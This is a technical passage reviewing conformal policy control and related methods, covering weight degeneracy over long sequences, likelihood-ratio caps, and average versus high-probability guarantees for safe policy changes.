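A lender that moves one approval cutoff can try every setting that matters, but a language model that writes 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32 has about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences, and only a tiny share of them can ever be tried. Prinster and colleagues give this difficulty as a main reason for conformal policy control. A table in their paper compares selected methods by the shift they handle, the size of the action space and the kind of loss. In this comparison, which is their own, conformal policy control is the only method listed for large or infinite action spaces and for every kind of loss.

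### Checking the authors' table

Weighted conformal prediction has been used with a very large action space, although the table lists it mainly for small or finite ones. The fluorescent protein tests covered 8,192 proteins, but in their virus test Fannjiang and colleagues designed stretches of 21 DNA letters, of which there are 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion. They could compute the design probabilities because their design distribution chose each letter independently, so a sequence's probability was a product of 21 numbers. The 2024 theorem by Prinster and colleagues doesn't limit the number of possible inputs. However, the method needs computable probabilities and policies that aren't too different, and both are harder to get with long sequences.

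The column on shifts lists "eventually safe" for online control of a robot's caution, but that is a condition on the robot's cautious settings, not a kind of shift. The bound by Lekeufack and colleagues for this method holds for any sequence of events, including people's reactions to the robot. The theorem for conformal policy control excludes such reactions, so a column for changes in the environment would have favoured the online method.

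The theorem for conformal policy control covers many rounds, but only with exact weights, which nobody can compute after a few rounds. The description of the method in its entry as handling many rounds is therefore true only in theory.

The next table adds each method's requirements and drawbacks. The action spaces listed are those used in the tests, not the largest the theory allows. "Average" means averaged over calibration data and new cases.

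| Method and case | Shift handled | Actions in the tests | Loss | Guarantee | What must be known | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction, logged decisions | One new policy, fixed in advance | Up to five options, or one continuous action | Missed coverage | Average | Both policies, sometimes a model of outcomes | Wide or infinite sets |
| Weighted conformal prediction, protein design | One new policy that depends on the data | 8,192 proteins; 4.4 trillion DNA sequences | Missed coverage | Average | Training and design distributions | Many model fits, or a data split |
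| Weighted conformal prediction, active learning | Many such policies in a row | Up to tens of thousands of records | Missed coverage | Average, with exact weights | The probability of every past choice | Computing time explodes with the number of rounds |
| Online conformal control, robot navigation | Any | Paths, belt speeds, trades | Bounded | Long-run average in every run | The loss after each step; an eventually safe setting | Losses before it adapts |
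| Conformal risk control, medical answers | None | 200 thresholds | Bounded; an extra term if not monotone | Average | Checked answers | Deletes some true claims |
| Accept-or-intervene rules, software agents | None, and the rule can cause one | Any tap, text or tool call, reduced to one score | Harm that the rule lets through | Average | Labelled steps or runs | Blocks harmless steps |
| Conformal policy control, sequence design | Many new policies in a row | About 10⁴⁸ sequences | Bounded | Average, with exact weights and a stability term | Action probabilities; a safe policy | Rejected proposals, or little change |
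| Small guarded steps, lending and driving | New policies and people's reactions | One cutoff, or a planned route | Monotone loss, or an unsafe route | High probability | A limit on how strongly people react | New data for every step |

### What long sequences do to the weights

Small changes to a policy can add up over a long sequence. Suppose two policies both write one token at a time, where a token is a symbol or a piece of a word. The likelihood ratio of a sequence is then the product of the ratios of its tokens. Under the old policy the average ratio is 1, so by the rule of thumb for effective sample size, n calibration sequences are worth about

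n / (average squared ratio)

equally weighted ones. If the tokens are independent and each has an average squared ratio of 1.1, the average for L tokens is 1.1ᴸ. The tokens may also depend on one another, as long as the average is 1.1 after every possible beginning of the sequence.

A value of 1.1 corresponds to a modest change, such as two equally likely tokens shifting to a ratio of 66:34. But the effective sample size of 1,000 calibration sequences then falls to about 467 at a length of 8 tokens, 47 at 32 and 2 at 64. At 256 tokens, 1.1²⁵⁶ is about 40 billion, so the effective sample size is almost zero.

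The number of possible actions doesn't appear in this formula. Two policies that differ at only one token have the same effective sample size whether the sequence has 32 tokens or 256. Long sequences are a problem because the policies can differ at more tokens. Keeping half of the effective sample size at 256 tokens requires an average squared ratio per token of at most 1.0027, which is about the difference between a 50:50 choice and a 52.6:47.4 choice.

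Suppose every one of the 256 tokens is such a two-way choice, and the new policy shifts the probabilities from 50:50 to 66:34. A typical sequence from the new policy is about 450,000 times as likely under that policy as under the old one. Even if the 1,000 calibration weights added up to their expected total of 1,000, the new sequence would have more than 99% of the total weight, so its prediction set would be infinite at any useful level of coverage.

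The calibration weights alone may not reveal that a new policy takes some actions far more often than the old policy did. Suppose the new policy takes an action 1% of the time that the old policy took once in a billion decisions, and otherwise behaves the same. The squared ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's then averages about 100,000 over the old policy's decisions. A log of 1,000 old decisions almost certainly doesn't contain the action, so its records all have the same weight and the effective sample size appears to be the full 1,000.

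### Why estimated ratios get worse

If users can't get a sequence's probability from the generator, they have to estimate the ratio and lose the exact guarantee. Prinster and colleagues point out that estimating the ratio from samples is also ill-posed in high dimensions.

Errors multiply across tokens. If an estimate is 1% too high at every token, the ratio for the whole sequence is 37% too high at 32 tokens and about 13 times its true value at 256.

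Another is that the old and new sequences hardly overlap. In the example with 256 two-way choices, an average old sequence contains 128 of the tokens that the new policy prefers, and an average new one contains 168. The chance that any of 10,000 old sequences contains 168 or more is below 1%. A classifier can easily tell the two groups apart, but the data give it little evidence on whether the odds for a new sequence should be a thousand to one or a million to one.

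Prinster and colleagues' method has, as they write, "done away with the need to estimate the density ratio altogether", mostly because they assume that both policies have computable probabilities. The algorithm still calculates the ratio for every calibration action. With the same assumption, weighted conformal prediction for a single change of policy wouldn't need estimates either. The cap adds a limit on how large the weights can get.

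### What the cap saves and what it costs

If the calibration data come from the safe policy π0, no weight under the capped policy can exceed β/ψ, where β is the cap and ψ is the normalising constant. The average weight is 1, so the average squared weight is at most β/ψ. The effective sample size is therefore at least

n × ψ/β.

In the earlier example with four proteins, 100 past orders and a cap of 1.56, ψ is 0.556 and the bound is 36. The actual effective sample size is 62, compared with 26 for the uncapped policy.

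ψ/β is also the acceptance rate for proposals from π0, so the effective sample size of the calibration data is at least the number of records that accept-reject sampling would keep.

A penalty on the average distance between two policies gives no such protection. Many training methods penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged under the new policy. For the action whose probability rose from one in a billion to 1%, this divergence is only 0.15, but the effective sample size falls by a factor of 100,000.

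But ψ shrinks as sequences get longer, and the drawbacks of a large shift return. The next table shows results for different caps applied to the 256 two-way choices, with 1,000 calibration sequences.

| Cap β | ψ | Effective sample size, at least | Proposals per accepted sequence, from π0 | Proposals per accepted sequence, from πt | Average favoured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00015 | 150 | 7 | 6,700 | 140 |
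| 1 | 0.0099 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 3 | 340 | 34 | 151 |
| None | 1 | almost 0 | not needed | 1 | 168 |

A tight cap preserves much of the data but keeps the policy close to the safe one. Loosening the cap lets the policy move further, but the agent then discards dozens of proposals for each one it uses, even when it draws them from the better source.

Calibration also limits the cap. The allowance for the next action is about β/(nψ + β) of the total weight, or 25% at β = 10. With a risk tolerance of 20%, the check would usually fail at β = 10 even if none of the 1,000 calibration sequences had violated the constraint. A laboratory with these data can therefore move only a little more than halfway from the safe policy to the optimised one, however good the optimised one is.

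Estimating ψ also becomes harder. The published algorithm averages over proposals from πt. At β = 0.001, with 10,000 proposals, this estimate has a typical error of about 57%, because πt hardly ever proposes the sequences that contribute most. Prinster and colleagues also give a formula that averages min(πt/π0, β) over proposals from π0, and its typical error here is about 2%.

Fannjiang and colleagues had a similar loss of samples on real data, without a cap. To test their intervals, they needed designed virus sequences whose fitness was already known, so they ran accept-reject sampling on 990,000 measured sequences. They kept several thousand with the least aggressive design and fewer than ten with the most aggressive one.

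### Average, high-probability and long-run guarantees

Conformal policy control limits only the expected loss. Seldonian algorithms, from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), use concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, to limit the chance of choosing a bad policy.

Suppose a company has tested one fixed policy 100 times and accepts a failure rate of up to 30%. The corrected average in conformal risk control passes the policy with up to 29 failures, since (29 + 1)/(100 + 1) is just under 30%. For 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 12.2 percentage points, so the Hoeffding check allows at most 17 failures. A policy with a true failure rate of 20% passes the conformal check 99% of the time and the Hoeffding check only 27% of the time. A policy with a true failure rate of 35% passes the conformal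 check 12% of the time and the Hoeffding check almost never.

Either guarantee implies a version of the other, but converting between them can require a much stricter limit. If the risk is at most 25% with 95% confidence, the expected loss is at most 0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 100% = 28.75%. In the other direction, a limit on the expected loss must be 1.5% or lower to ensure, on its own, that the risk is at most 30% with 95% confidence.

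The difference grows when the data come from another policy. If weights can be as large as W, the Hoeffding margin is proportional to W/√n, while the conformal allowance for the next action is proportional to W/n. With 1,000 records and W = 10, the margin is 39 percentage points and the allowance is about one percentage point. Inequalities that account for variance give a smaller margin, and the conformal guarantee adds a stability term to its allowance. Still, for policies over long sequences, a high-probability guarantee can require far more data.

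Prinster and colleagues conclude that neither type of guarantee is better in every respect. As with the clinic's filter, a high-probability guarantee suits a user who calibrates once, such as the manufacturer of an insulin pump, and an average guarantee suits a user who calibrates often.

Online methods limit errors over the long run, which suits the robot at the conveyor belt but would not help with a single expensive batch of proteins.

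### Averages and individual decisions

In *Conformal prediction and human decision making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) question how much conformal guarantees help people make decisions. One difficulty is that a person usually decides about one case, and an average can hide poor results for a small group, as it did for the florist's back-street deliveries. Suppose a system's treatment recommendations do harm in 5% of cases on average, but far more often in a small group of patients. A doctor who can see that her patient belongs to that group learns almost nothing useful from the 5% figure, and may be misled by it.

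Prinster and colleagues concede this point. They argue that an average guarantee is natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular context. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system wants to know the 5%. Separate calibration for known groups, as with the florist's two routes, would also help the doctor.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision theoretic foundations for conformal prediction* that prediction sets are particularly suitable for people who want to avoid bad outcomes. A doctor could, for example, choose the treatment whose worst result across the diagnoses in the set is the least bad. This gives her a clear rule, but the set can still miss the true diagnosis more often for patients like hers than for others.

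Prinster and colleagues cite several experiments in which prediction sets were useful to human decision-makers, including *Conformal prediction sets improve human decision making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). But they agree with Hullman and colleagues that the methods have advanced faster than their practical impact. They suggest this is because people rarely want predictions for their own sake, and propose controlling the consequences of decisions instead.

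Conformal policy control does that, because it limits the harm itself. But it limits only the average harm across contexts, so the doctor can't use it to answer her question about her patient.

### Which methods have faced the same test

Most direct comparisons are between similar methods. On the fluorescent proteins, ordinary weights often gave wider intervals than weights that account for feedback. In the campus video, a robot that directly adjusted its caution reached its goal sooner than one that steered around adaptive prediction sets. On the polyp images, correcting for a non-monotone loss made almost no difference.

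At least two tests compared methods with different kinds of guarantee. In active learning, multistep weights maintained their coverage over 70 rounds, while adaptive conformal inference lost it. In medical answers, generalised conformal risk control kept more true claims than Learn Then Test. Neither result shows that the losing method is worse, because its guarantee was different.

The published tests of conformal policy control compare capped policies with uncapped ones, so they don't show whether the method earns more reward than a Seldonian algorithm at the same level of safety, or how many early failures it avoids compared with an online method.

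An experiment on the artificial sequence task could answer both questions by comparing three agents. The first would calibrate the cap before each round. The second would start from the same safe policy, lower the cap after each infeasible sequence and raise it slightly after each feasible one. The third would raise the cap only when a high-probability test allowed it. All three would have the same data and limit, and the experiment would compare their numbers of infeasible sequences in the first rounds and their best scores at the end.

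Even this would not rank the methods for every case. A robot in a crowd can't use likelihood ratios, and a lender that learns about defaults only after two years can't adjust its cutoff after every loan.
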